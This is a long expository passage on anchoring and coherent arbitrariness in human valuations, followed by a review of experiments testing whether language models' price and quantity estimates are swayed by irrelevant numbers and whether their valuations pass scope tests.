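The part specific to each question was small but sensible. In another experiment, people found a company's behavior equally outrageous whether the injury was mild or severe, but they wanted more punishment and higher damages when it was severe. The company's size affected only the damages, presumably because people reasoned that a payment that would hurt a small firm might be trivial for a large one. This suggests that they understood dollars as money somebody has to pay rather than as points on a scale.

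The multipliers themselves may be arbitrary, but that is harder to establish. If generous and strict jurors differed in some real way, their average awards should be related to other facts about them. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein found no significant relation between people's average awards and their demographics, or the importance they gave to malice or harm. But they may not have measured the right things. Juror B might believe that companies ignore any fine below a million dollars, which is a real disagreement with Juror A about how companies behave. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade acknowledge that nobody yet had the data to say how much of the variation is arbitrary.

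They see anchoring as a further sign of arbitrariness, because a number in the question can serve as a modulus. In an experiment they describe, visitors to the same museum first considered paying either $5 or $400 a year to save 50,000 seabirds from oil spills. Those who had considered $5 then offered $20 on average, and those who had considered $400 offered $143. The visitors also estimated the height of California's tallest redwood. Those who had first considered 180 feet gave an average of 282 feet, and those who had considered 1,200 feet gave 844. An estimate of a tree's height doesn't express concern, so attitudes alone can't explain why people are so easily anchored. A weak grasp of the units, whether feet or dollars, could explain both results.

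Ariely and colleagues reply that people should know what a dollar buys, but this argument is stronger for shoppers than for jurors. A student bidding on a keyboard can think of other things she could do with $50. A juror is spending a company's money, probably in amounts she has never handled, and may have little idea of what losing $5 million would do to the company. She may know that a bigger firm should pay more than a smaller one without knowing how much either should pay.

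Ariely and colleagues also point to their experiment with noise and a vinegar drink, which found the same pattern without money. But the anchor may have changed how people judged lengths of time. Someone who has just considered three minutes of noise may feel that two minutes is short, even if she dislikes the noise as much as before.

### Changing the scale or changing the judgment

In 2012 Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon developed this idea into a general theory of anchoring, which they call scale distortion. In their view, an anchor often changes how people use a response scale without changing their impression of the thing they are judging. Suppose someone thinks about a 10-pound cat and then estimates the weight of a horse. After the small number, 1,000 pounds seems like more than it otherwise would, so she might answer 800 even though she imagines the same horse. They hold that this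 happens even with objective units such as pounds, calories and meters.

Asking about the same quality on two scales can show whether people's impression changed or only their use of one scale. If the cat made the horse seem lighter, people should also describe the horse as lighter on a scale other than pounds, whereas if the cat only affected their use of pounds, the effect should be limited to pounds. Frederick and Mochon's experiments found the second pattern. Considering a number changed people's answers on that number's scale but not their related judgments on similar scales.

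In one of the noise experiments, the anchor similarly raised students' prices without detectably changing how they ranked the noise among other annoyances. Together with Frederick and Mochon's results, this makes a change in how students used dollars a more likely explanation of those prices.

The theory also casts doubt on an inference that Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade drew from absolute units. In an experiment they describe, 114 people set punitive damages for a child's injury, a business fraud, or both. The compensation was $500,000 for the injury and $10 million for the fraud.

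| Median punitive damages | Child's injury | Business fraud |
|---|---|---|
| People who judged one case | $2 million | $5 million |
| People who judged both | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |

This time the order of the two cases reversed, which a change in k cannot explain. Kahneman and his coauthors conclude that seeing the injured child made people less outraged by the fraud. They reason that "big" can mean different sizes for an eagle and a car, but a meter is the same length for both, so a context that changes someone's estimate in meters must have changed what she perceives. By the same logic, a context that changes her award in dollars must have changed what she feels.

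If scale distortion is right, this does not follow, because people can use meters and dollars differently from one moment to the next. Those who judged only the fraud had just read $10 million, while those who judged only the injury had read $500,000. The larger number might have produced the larger award without any more outrage. The reversal would then appear because people who judged both cases had to use dollars the same way for each. The researchers also mention similar effects on ratings of outrage, which favors their explanation. But a rating can be relative, as "big" is, so the fraud may have seemed very outrageous for a fraud and only mildly outrageous next to a hurt child.

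Scale distortion probably can't explain all anchoring, though. If an anchor works by changing how large other numbers on the scale feel, its influence should fade once people have considered several other numbers. Bahník tested this in *Anchoring without scale distortion* (2021) by placing twelve questions about different values on the same scale between each anchor and the estimate it was meant to influence. The anchors still had a robust effect, while the number people had considered just before an estimate had little effect. Yoon and Fong found that a random price still influenced bids weeks later, which is also difficult to explain as a temporary change in how people used dollars, because the participants must have seen many other prices in between.

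These results are compatible with Frederick and Mochon's if anchoring has more than one cause. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) treats scale distortion and insufficient adjustment as the two leading theories, and proposes people's reluctance to go to extremes as a further cause. It would be a mistake to assume that one mechanism explains every anchored price. Someone who bids $56 for a keyboard may have a higher opinion of it, may have adjusted too little from $90, or may be using a larger dollar amount than usual to express the same opinion.

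A shifted level can come from the response scale, so it does not by itself show that an attitude is missing. Jurors A and B could be equally angry at the third company, and their awards don't show that either of them had no view of its conduct. Nor does one award show that Juror B believes $30 million is the right punishment, even though the company would have to pay it. A different number in the instructions might have led her to name $3 million with the same anger. The experiments give better grounds for attributing anger to jurors than for attributing a belief in a particular amount.

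## Language models shown an irrelevant number

An experimenter who wants to know how a juror would have answered without a particular number in the instructions has to ask a different juror, but a language model can answer the same question again with no memory of the first time. A language model is a program that takes in text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and writes an answer by drawing one token after another. Its context is the text available to it when it answers, including its own earlier answers in the same conversation. A new conversation starts without those answers, so a researcher can show the model an anchor in 100 conversations, leave it out of another 100, and compare the results.

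Researchers who show language models an irrelevant number have asked them about facts, such as the weight of a pelican, much more often than about prices. The number can cause an error in an estimate of a fact, but not in what a model would pay for a docking station, which has no right answer. Coherent arbitrariness concerns prices, so the work on facts is only indirect evidence about it.

### Estimates of facts

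In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran several classic psychology experiments on gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Bose measured anchoring with an index that psychologists also use with people. The index is the difference between the median estimates after a high and a low anchor, divided by the difference between the anchors. If anchors of 100 and 300 lead to median estimates of 150 and 250, the index is 0.5. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. Bose puts the typical human figure at about 0.49.

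On general-knowledge questions, the model's median index was exactly 0. On questions about invented quantities, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01. Telling the model that it was taking part in a study of anchoring made almost no difference. Bose points out that the anchor was the only information available about an invented quantity, so using it may have been sensible.

Bose also suggests that the model lacks the partial reliance on an anchor that people show when they know something about the answer. This seems premature, because the experiment included no questions on which the model had only partial information. Questions about prices may well be of this kind, since a model's training text presumably includes many retail prices for keyboards but nothing about what a keyboard is worth to the model.

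Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, found results between the two extremes. They tested 11 models in two ways. In the first test, the model judged whether Norway has more or fewer than a given number of fjords, such as 2,500, and then estimated the number. In the second, it read an unrelated sentence, such as one saying that a slot machine had stopped on 114, just before estimating the weight of a pelican. They usually collected 100 answers per condition. They counted a question as anchored if the answers shifted significantly and the shift was large enough, with an index above 0.4 in the first test or an average change of more than 20 percent in the second.

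| Model | Questions anchored after a comparison with the number | Questions anchored after an unrelated number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning mode | 33% | 5% |

All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the first two are also small, with half a billion (0.5B) and 8 billion (8B) parameters, the values a model learns in training. The larger models, and those that write out their reasoning before answering, were much less sensitive to unrelated numbers. Comparison questions still affected about a third of their answers, though the two columns use different criteria and aren't strictly comparable. Anchors also influence people more when they seem relevant.

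The percentages probably overstate how often answers moved toward the number. Huang and colleagues ignored the direction of the change, so a question also counted as anchored if the answers moved away from the number. Asking two of the smaller models to think carefully did not reduce anchoring. Making them set out a standard for the answer before giving one reduced the overall share of anchored questions from 35 to 25 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at about 40 percent in Qwen2.5-7B.

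A model's susceptibility to an anchor may depend more on its confidence than on its accuracy. In earlier behavioral work, Hillary Owusu and Naomi Feldman found that confident models could resist an anchor even when they were wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. This would fit Bose's results, since a model can hardly be confident about a quantity that somebody has just made up.

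Written answers can hide small effects, because an anchor may make other answers more likely without changing the one a model gives. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, therefore measured the probability each model gave to every percentage from 0 to 100. The questions resembled the one about African countries in the United Nations, with anchors such as 10 and 65. Higher anchors mostly raised the average answer, weighted by these probabilities, by amounts that varied widely between models. But the six models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, were small and already dated at the time. Earlier studies, now mainly of historical interest, compared the written answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 after high and low anchors and found similar shifts.

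### Where in the network the number acts

It is hard to tell whether an anchor changes a person's judgment or only the number they use to express it. Language models might seem to offer a way to find out, because researchers can inspect and change a model's internal state while it runs.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, tried this with 100 factual questions. Each had nine possible answers, including the right one and both anchors. The prompt began with a sentence about a slot machine that showed one of the anchors. In a control prompt, a row of X's of the same length replaced the number. They tested two small, old models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions.

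Openly random numbers from a slot machine shifted the average answers of all four models toward the anchor. The shifts were 2 to 20 percent of the range of possible answers. If the options ran from 15 to 49 days, a 20 percent shift would be about 7 days. Openly random numbers had little effect on prices in the human experiments with dice and spreadsheets, but those experiments didn't ask about facts, so the difference may come from the type of question.

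To trace the effect, Owusu and colleagues used the scores (called logits) that a model gives to each option just before it answers:

m = score of the right answer − score of the anchor

A slot-machine number typically lowered m, meaning that the anchor became more competitive with the right answer. A model of this kind has about 30 layers, whose components pass information to later components. The researchers ranked the connections between components by their estimated contribution to the drop in m. They ran the control prompt again, kept the top-ranked connections as they were, and overwrote everything else with values from the run with the anchor. Suppose m is 6 in the control run, 2 when they overwrite everything, and 5 when they spare only the top-ranked connections. Those connections then recover (5 − 2)/(6 − 2), or three-quarters, of the lost difference.

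The best method recovered 92 to 97 percent on average across sets of connections of different sizes. Small sets were less reliable. With low anchors, the top 5 percent of connections recovered 92 percent in the base version of Qwen but only 41 percent in the tuned version of Llama. About two-thirds of the top connections were the same for low and high anchors, and connections chosen with one anchor worked almost as well for the other. So a model seems to use mostly the same connections to handle high and low numbers. But tuning can change which connections matter most. When the team used the connections found in the tuned version of Qwen on the base version, recovery fell from 92 to 29 percent.

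The route ran mainly through the middle and later layers in Qwen and through earlier ones in Llama. Huang and colleagues had also found the effect in early layers, using a different method and ten questions, but they ran this test only on Llama-3.1-8B. The layers involved in anchoring therefore differ between models.

Neither experiment supports the view that a model gathers information in its early layers and expresses an answer in its late layers. A more direct approach would copy the human studies of scale distortion and check whether a number that changes a model's estimate of the pelican's weight in kilograms also changes its description of how heavy the pelican is.

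### Prices in a negotiation

An anchor can also affect a negotiation. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models negotiate over 161 items from online classified ads, such as a stool or an apartment. They gave each side a target price. In one condition they also told the seller to open above its target, and in another they warned the buyer about this tactic.

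With each of the four models used for both roles (GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5), the agreed price was higher when the seller opened high. The seller's average gain was between 0.37 and 0.63 on the study's scale, or roughly 26 to 44 percent of the gap between the two target prices. In one apartment negotiation, the seller asked for $2,550 and settled for $2,150 without the instruction to open high. With the instruction, the seller asked for $2,750 and settled for $2,450. Warning the buyer reduced the effect without removing it.

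Reasoning models did somewhat better as buyers. QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, lost 0.26 points to the high opening, while Qwen2.5 lost 0.41. With the warning, QwQ lost nothing. OpenAI's o1 lost about as much as GPT-4o without the warning, and less with it. All of these models are now old.

These results reveal little about coherent arbitrariness, because a seller's opening price is evidence about what the seller will accept, not an irrelevant number. A buyer who raises an offer in response may be bargaining sensibly. The instruction could also have made the seller hold out for more throughout the negotiation. And because the prompt set the buyer's target, the experiment couldn't show whether the anchor would have changed a value the model had arrived at by itself.

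### A Social Security number for a model

Wadi and Fredette (2025), in *A Monte-Carlo Sampling Framework For Reliable Evaluation of Large Language Models*, followed the 2003 classroom experiment much more closely. They told 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their Social Security number ended in either 15 or 95. They then asked each model whether it would buy a product for that many dollars, and the most it would pay. A control group saw no Social Security number and answered a purchase question without a price. The products were coffee pods, a docking station, paper towels, a paperback book, a weighted vest and women's shorts. Each conversation covered one product, and the researchers aimed for 100 conversations per product and condition.

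| Condition | Average stated WTP |
|---|---|
| Number ending in 15 | $30.64 |
| No number | $46.33 |
| Number ending in 95 | $77.95 |

The average price after the high number was 2.5 times the average after the low one, within the range of 2.2 to 3.5 from the classroom. The average price rose by 59 cents for each extra dollar in the anchor. These averages warrant some caution because they combine very different models and include some extreme answers. The standard deviation for the docking station was $207, more than twice its average price.

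Wadi and Fredette also report an average correlation of 0.70 between the number and the price, compared with 0.39 for the students, and conclude that the models tend to be more susceptible than people. But the two correlations aren't directly comparable, because a correlation based on two anchors depends heavily on how much the answers vary after the same anchor. A model that always answered $50 after the low number and $51 after the high one would have a correlation of 1, even though its price moved by only a dollar. The students' answers varied because they had different tastes and incomes, while repeated answers from one model vary only because of random draws. Some of the models gave the same price almost every time.

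The average correlation was above 0.99 for GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, but close to zero for GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 2 70B. It is therefore risky to generalize from one model to another, even within the same company.

These correlations also give some indication of whether a model's prices keep an orderly structure. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the correlation was 0.95 for the docking station, 0.08 for the shorts and −0.31 for the coffee pods. With about 100 answers after each number, the negative result is unlikely to be chance. If an anchor only changed the multiplier k in v(x) = k · f(x), it would move all of a model's prices in the same direction. The formula therefore seems to fail for this model, though the correlations of some others are compatible with it. Correlations cannot establish that the ratios between prices stayed the same. Checking that would require each model's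 price for each product after each number, which Wadi and Fredette do not report.

A model may also treat the question about its WTP as a question about the market price. Wadi and Fredette measure accuracy by comparing stated WTP with the list price, and call the difference a prediction error. This would be a mistake with a human shopper, since someone who would pay only $30 for a $50 docking station has not mispredicted anything. But a model will never own a docking station, so guessing the retail price may be the most natural way for it to answer. The experiment would then have measured an anchored estimate of a fact rather than a valuation.

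### What a direct test needs

A search of preprints found no direct analogue of the 2003 design, with a random anchor, several goods, and measurements of both the level of valuations and the ratios between them. Such a test would be fairly inexpensive to run, and the human studies show what to include.

The model should be able to tell that the anchor is random. It might treat a Social Security number in its instructions as part of the task, because the number comes from the developer. Letting the model call a random number generator would be closer to the Amsterdam experiment, in which people rolled their own dice. The test should use many numbers across the range of plausible prices, with new ones for each conversation. It should also include a group that sees a suggested price, to check whether the model responds differently to a number that seems somewhat relevant.

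The goods should include pairs with an obvious order, such as an ordinary kettle and a better one, as well as goods from different categories. Some should come in several quantities. Invented goods would also help, since they have no retail price for the model to recall. Bose's results suggest that an anchor could affect those much more strongly.

Repeated samples are necessary because a single answer can be misleading. In Wadi and Fredette's control group, the standard deviation of a model's prices for one product was as high as 44 percent of the average. With that much variation, two answers would typically differ by about 60 percent of the average price, even with no anchor. The average of 100 answers would have a standard error of only 4.4 percent. However, those answers would still come from one model responding to one prompt, so the researcher should vary the wording too. The anchoring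 demonstration in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) combined nine models with different system prompts, anchors, questions, ways of presenting the anchor and rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 versions. A researcher who picked a version after seeing the results could easily pick one that suited her, so she should commit to the design and analysis in advance.

### Pricing goods together or apart

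The researcher also has to decide whether the model prices all the goods in one context or each in a separate one. In a single context, the model can see the $15 it gave for the ordinary kettle and name a somewhat higher price for the better one, much as the precedent account says people rely on their earlier choices. The two prices would then look orderly even if the model would have priced the better kettle quite differently in a separate context.

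A researcher can ask a model about each good in a separate conversation, showing it the same anchor each time, so that the model has no earlier price to match. If the prices still form an orderly set, the order must come from the model's training and the prompt. There is no equivalent test with people, because an experimenter can't make a student forget the wine she has just priced. Using a separate group for each good avoids this problem, but then the prices come from different people.

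Models can give inconsistent answers when they answer related questions separately. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports strong evidence of incoherence in forecasts of financial returns when researchers asked about one event at a time. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them at their own stated probabilities. Suppose a model puts the chance that a stock will rise at 60 percent in one conversation, and the chance that it won't at 60 percent in another. Someone could sell the model a bet that pays $1 on each outcome for 60 cents apiece, collect $1.20 and pay out only $1. Adding statistics to the prompt reduced the incoherence in the forecasts, while adding instructions increased it. Prices given in separate conversations could be inconsistent in similar ways.

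The effect of letting a model see its earlier answers is less clear. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's confidence in single answers with its confidence over five turns of building on its own replies. Confidence fell slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.6, contrary to the hypothesis that it would rise, and did not change significantly for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models are newer than those in the pricing studies, but the experiment was small, and a model could become less confident in a price and still stick to it.

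### Three possible results

The prices in the next table are invented. They illustrate what a researcher might find if a model priced three goods in separate contexts after being shown a random number, either $10 or $80. Each figure is the average of a small batch of answers, and each batch is repeated to show whether the result holds.

| Result | Good | $10, batch 1 | $10, batch 2 | $80, batch 1 | $80, batch 2 |
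|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent arbitrariness | Ordinary kettle | $15 | $16 | $30 | $31 |
| | Better kettle | $21 | $22 | $43 | $42 |
| | Backpack | $30 | $31 | $61 | $60 |
| Stable valuation | Ordinary kettle | $25 | $24 | $25 | $26 |
| | Better kettle | $35 | $34 | $34 | $36 |
| | Backpack | $50 | $51 | $50 | $49 |
| Plain noise | Ordinary kettle | $22 | $41 | $38 | $19 |
| | Better kettle | $45 | $18 | $24 | $33 |
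| | Backpack | $27 | $35 | $20 | $38 |

In the rows for coherent arbitrariness, the higher number doubles every price, and the better kettle costs about 1.4 times as much as the ordinary one whichever number the model saw. The model with stable valuations has nearly the same price ratios, but the random number doesn't change its prices. With plain noise, the order of the goods changes from one batch to the next. All three goods average $30 over the four batches, so a larger sample would show that the model doesn't distinguish between them.

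Real results could easily be messier. A model might price everything at about $12 after the low number and about $75 after the high one, much as gpt-oss-120B did with invented quantities. The price level would then be arbitrary, but the prices would have hardly any coherent structure. Or the number might raise the price of the kettles but not that of the backpack, as the uneven correlations for Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest.

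Changing the random number partway through a conversation would show how much the model's prices depend on the shared context. Suppose the model with arbitrary prices is shown $10 and prices the ordinary kettle at $15, then is shown $80 and prices the better kettle. In a separate context, $80 would lead it to price the better kettle at about $43. If it answers about $21 when the earlier price is visible, it has kept the two prices consistent instead of following the new anchor. The researcher could also edit the conversation so that the model appears to have priced the ordinary kettle at $40. If its price for the better kettle then rises to about $56, the model is following the price in the conversation, whether or not it gave that price itself.

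## Language models answering a water-quality valuation survey

Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, carried out part of the test just described. They asked six language models to value nine versions of one good, cleaner rivers and lakes, and sampled each answer independently, so a model had no earlier answer to match. They did not show the models a random number, so the experiment can't show whether one would have changed the valuations. But it shows how orderly the valuations are and how their level compares with the valuations of people who took the same survey.

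### Nine policies and ten taxes

Economists use surveys like this one to value goods that nobody sells. Vossler, Dolph and colleagues (2023), in *Valuing improvements in the ecological integrity of local and regional waters*, asked households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins about policies that would improve water quality and raise their taxes. Barncard (2023), in *Clearer picture of watershed quality helps people put dollar values on improvements*, reports that about 2,000 households took part and that the taxes ranged from $20 to $750 a year. Each household said how it would vote on a policy at a stated cost, a more familiar task than naming a maximum price.

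Alexander and Kling gave the models the same text. It describes six levels of water quality, from Level 1 (natural) to Level 6 (extremely degraded). The nine scenarios combine three possible improvements with three places. A policy could raise every area by one level, bring every area below Level 3 up to Level 3, or bring every area below Level 2 up to Level 2. It could apply to the household's own watershed, to a distant watershed of the same size, or to the whole study region, which includes the home and is about 25 times as large.

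Each model was asked to advise a four-person household with an income of $35,000, $75,000 or $200,000. It could reason freely but had to end with a yes or no. The researchers posed each scenario at ten tax levels, from $20 to $3,000 a year for five years, and collected ten votes from each model at each level. The six models cast 16,200 votes (9 × 10 × 3 × 10 × 6), all but two of them readable. The researchers recorded their predictions about income and the study region before the second of two rounds.

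### From votes to a price

The share of yes votes should fall as the tax rises. Alexander and Kling's main measure of WTP is the first tax at which fewer than half of the votes are yes. This is coarse with only ten taxes, so they also fitted a smooth curve:

Pr(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − βt)))

Here t is the tax, α reflects how readily the model would vote for the policy if it were free, and β is how quickly support falls with each extra dollar. The probability of a yes is exactly one half when α − βt is zero, which happens at a tax of α/β. At that tax the model is as likely to recommend the policy as to reject it, so:

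WTP = α/β

Claude Sonnet 5's estimated WTP for a one-level improvement in the home watershed is $1,155 a year at an income of $75,000. Values of 4.62 for α and 0.004 for β would produce that estimate. The curve would then predict 93 percent yes votes at $500, 50 percent at $1,155 and 3 percent at $2,000. Doubling both α and β would make the votes more consistent, with almost all of them yes at $500 and no at $2,000, but WTP would still be $1,155. The ratio α/β therefore measures how much the model would have the household pay, separately from how much its votes vary. The ratio is not meaningful if β is close to zero, because a model that votes yes at every tax has no price at which it switches.

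### Scope tests

Economists check whether survey answers change when they should, a property they call theoretical validity, because nobody knows what a cleaner Ohio River is worth to a household. A scope test checks how the answers respond to the amount of the good, since a larger good should be worth at least as much as a smaller one that it contains. Bringing every area up to Level 2 achieves everything that a minimum of Level 3 would, and more. An adviser who recommends paying up to $500 for the Level 3 policy but only $400 for the Level 2 policy has therefore made a mistake, whatever clean water is worth. Since the test doesn't use the true value, answers can pass it even if they are all far too high or too low.

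The amount people say they would pay for a benefit often depends very little on its scope, or size. William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds a year, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people picture one exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers, and their feeling about this image largely determines the price they give. The number of birds has little effect unless something draws attention to it.

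Seeing two quantities together draws people's attention to the number, as in Frederick and Fischhoff's 1998 study of toilet paper and applesauce, and helps them judge whether 20,000 is a lot. They respond more strongly to quantity as a result, but the response can still be odd. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people divided money among species whose populations had declined. A steeper decline added about the same sum for popular and unpopular species, although one would expect it to matter more for an animal people care more about.

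Economists disagree about how much this damages the method. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, Carson (1997) replied to critics who had said few scope tests with independent samples existed by counting more than 30. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) support the view that failing a statistical scope test is not enough to dismiss a study. The form of the question also matters. In *Consistency and construction in stated WTP for health risk reductions*, Bateman and Brouwer asked about reducing skin cancer risk for one person or for a whole household, and yes/no answers passed their scope tests while open-ended answers failed.

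The models faced something like the harder design, the one with separate groups, because they could not compare scenarios. But they could refer to the six described levels, whereas the question about birds gave people no way to tell a large number from a small one.

### Two models that pass

Two of the older models failed the most basic test, that support should fall as the cost rises. In the first round, at an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 draws, even when the policy would add $3,000 a year to the household's taxes. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87 percent of the time at that tax. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the tax when the watershed was distant, but voted yes almost regardless of the tax when it was the household's own. Only the two newest models had clear demand curves throughout. At $3,000, Claude Sonnet 5 never voted yes and GPT-5.6 Terra voted yes 8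 percent of the time.

The prompt listed "No" before "Yes" and the researchers did not test the reverse order, so a tendency to choose the second option could explain some of the flat curves. The same tendency could also raise the estimates for the other models.

Sonnet 5 and Terra also passed every other test that Alexander and Kling could score. The table gives the estimates from the fitted curves at an income of $75,000, with the averages from the human survey.

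| Policy | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home watershed, one level better | $1,155 | $1,623 | $316 |
| Home watershed, at least Level 2 | $1,808 | $3,156 | $492 |
| Home watershed, at least Level 3 | $1,220 | $1,184 | $217 |
| Distant watershed, one level better | $462 | $925 | $165 |
| Distant watershed, at least Level 2 | $651 | $801 | $225 |
| Distant watershed, at least Level 3 | $485 | $541 | $95 |
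| Whole region, one level better | $1,463 | $2,066 | $300 |
| Whole region, at least Level 2 | $1,753 | $3,156 | $463 |
| Whole region, at least Level 3 | $1,058 | $1,747 | $207 |

Both models put a higher value on a minimum of Level 2 than on a minimum of Level 3 everywhere, and a higher value on the home watershed than on the distant one. The test of region size requires only that the whole region be worth no less than the home watershed inside it. Sonnet 5's fitted estimates are slightly lower for the whole region than for the home watershed in two of the three comparisons, but not significantly, and its main measure does not show this reversal. Vossler and colleagues found that people also would not pay extra when a policy extended beyond their own watershed. Terra's estimates for two of the three improvements rose by 27 and 48 percent when the policy covered the whole region.

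Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed this test in five of eight comparisons. For example, Sonnet 4.5 answered that a household with an income of $35,000 would pay up to $1,620 a year to bring its own watershed up to Level 3, but only $919 to do the same for the whole region, including that watershed.

The tests were lenient about values above $3,000, the top of the range. The researchers left a comparison unscored if support for both policies stayed at or above half even at $3,000, and many other comparisons passed by default because one of the two values was above the range. This most affects the results for the highest income, $200,000. Willingness to pay never fell as income rose in 69 scored comparisons, but many of the estimates at $200,000 are known only to exceed $3,000.

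Alexander and Kling point out that a model could also pass by applying a rule of thumb learned in training, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance. Suppose a model recommends any water policy that costs up to 1.5 percent of income if it covers the home, and up to 0.6 percent if it doesn't. With an income of $75,000, the limits are $1,125 and $450, close to two of Sonnet 5's estimates. This rule ignores what the policy does to the water, but it would pass every test in the study because the tests only require a minimum of Level 2 to be worth *at least* as much as a minimum of Level 3.

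Sonnet 5 can't be following a rule quite that crude, because its estimate for Level 2 in the home watershed is $588 above its estimate for Level 3, nearly four times the standard error of the difference. But a rule with a bonus for Level 2 would fit these estimates, and the tests can't distinguish that rule from weighing each policy on its merits. The models may also have learned from the economics literature which answers pass scope tests.

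### Four to six times what people would pay

On average, Sonnet 5's estimates are about four times as high as people's, and Terra's are about six times as high. The multiple varies by policy, from 2.8 for a one-level improvement in the distant watershed to 5.6 for a minimum of Level 3 in the home watershed for Sonnet 5, and from 3.6 to 8.4 for Terra. People valued the Level 2 policies more than twice as highly as the Level 3 policies, whereas Sonnet 5 valued them only 1.3 to 1.7 times as highly. By the grades of structure introduced earlier, the models come close to sharing people's order, with rank correlations across the nine policies of about 0.87 for Sonnet 5 and 0.80 for Terra, but they don't share people's ratios.

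Both models also respond more strongly to income than people usually do. As household income goes from $35,000 to $75,000, WTP rises by 1.0 to 2.2 percent for each 1 percent of extra income (the income elasticity). Surveys of people usually find elasticities well below one. Over this income range, an elasticity of 2.2 would raise WTP more than fivefold, while an elasticity of 0.5 would raise it by less than half.

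Some of the gap in level may come from the proposed taxes, which stopped at $750 for people but went up to $3,000 for the models. *Referendum contingent valuation estimates* shows that estimates from yes/no votes can depend on which amounts respondents are shown. One reason is that the proposed cost may act as an anchor. *Referendum contingent valuation, anchoring, and willingness to pay for public goods* (Green, Jacowitz and colleagues, 1998) found that yes/no answers implied a systematically higher average WTP than open-ended answers. Kahneman and colleagues report that the average was about four times as high for the two public goods in that paper's experiment with museum visitors. If some households had faced a tax of $3,000, a few would probably have voted yes, and the human averages might have been higher.

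Two of the models had an even larger gap between formats. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling asked the four older models for the highest tax a household with an income of $100,000 should accept. Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650 across the nine scenarios, and GPT-4o mini's from $400 to $1,200. Yet when advising a household earning only $75,000, Haiku always voted yes at $3,000, and GPT-4o mini usually did. The two formats gave such different answers that it is hard to say what either model's valuation was.

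Letting a model reason before it named a figure also raised its open-ended answers, by a factor of 2.8 for Haiku and 2.3 for GPT-4o, although the policy and the household stayed the same. These results come closer to coherent arbitrariness than any others in the study. But reasoning, unlike a random number, might lead a model to a better answer, so it isn't clearly an irrelevant influence. The two multipliers also don't show whether the nine policies kept the same relative values.

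### Hotel rooms with a view

Choices between goods that differ in several ways can provide a stricter test of structure. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had three models choose hotel rooms in Hong Kong for a user who relied on them to decide. Each model made 240 choices between two rooms, which cost HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night and differed in six other features. The researchers fitted a curve of the same general kind and divided each feature's weight by the weight of price to get the WTP for that feature. If a harbor view adds as much to a room's appeal as a HK$300 discount, the WTP for the view is HK$300.

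They then swapped the two rooms in every pair and asked again. The table gives willingness to pay (WTP) in Hong Kong dollars before and after the swap. The last column comes from a survey of hotel guests by Masiero, Heo and Pan (2015).

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor view | 511, 193 | 116, 365 | 264, 241 | 771 |
| Each higher floor | 8, 28 | 11, 4 | 11, 11 | 22 |
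| Club access | 1,874, 1,529 | 1,349, 1,473 | 849, 725 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 325, 517 | 304, 211 | 165, 157 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287, 1,259 | 377, 378 | 128, 190 | 164 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616, 1,234 | 712, 747 | 439, 403 | 122 |

All three models favored better amenities and lower prices. Several smaller models did not. Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first room, and some of the fitted curves implied a preference for higher prices.

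The larger models' valuations of the features differed, and not by a single multiplier. In the original order, Llama's valuation of the view was about twice Gemini's, and its valuation of the smartphone was ten times Gemini's. The models' valuations of the view were lower than the guests', and their valuations of club access were far higher.

Swapping the rooms left most of GPT-4o's larger valuations nearly unchanged but tripled the value of the view. GPT-4o valued drinks in the minibar 2.6 times as much as the view in the original order, but valued the view 1.7 times as much as the drinks after the swap. This is almost the opposite of coherent arbitrariness, since an irrelevant change affected the order of two features more than the overall level. But the first estimate for the view was imprecise and not significantly different from zero, so some of the reversal may be noise.

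Rewording the room descriptions changed Gemini's valuations little, GPT-4o's more, and Llama's the most, with a few of Llama's becoming negative. A longer description of the view, which mentioned famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets, roughly doubled the view's value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. A view of sunsets over the water is arguably a better view, so the higher price isn't necessarily a mistake, though Reusens and colleagues treat it as a framing effect.

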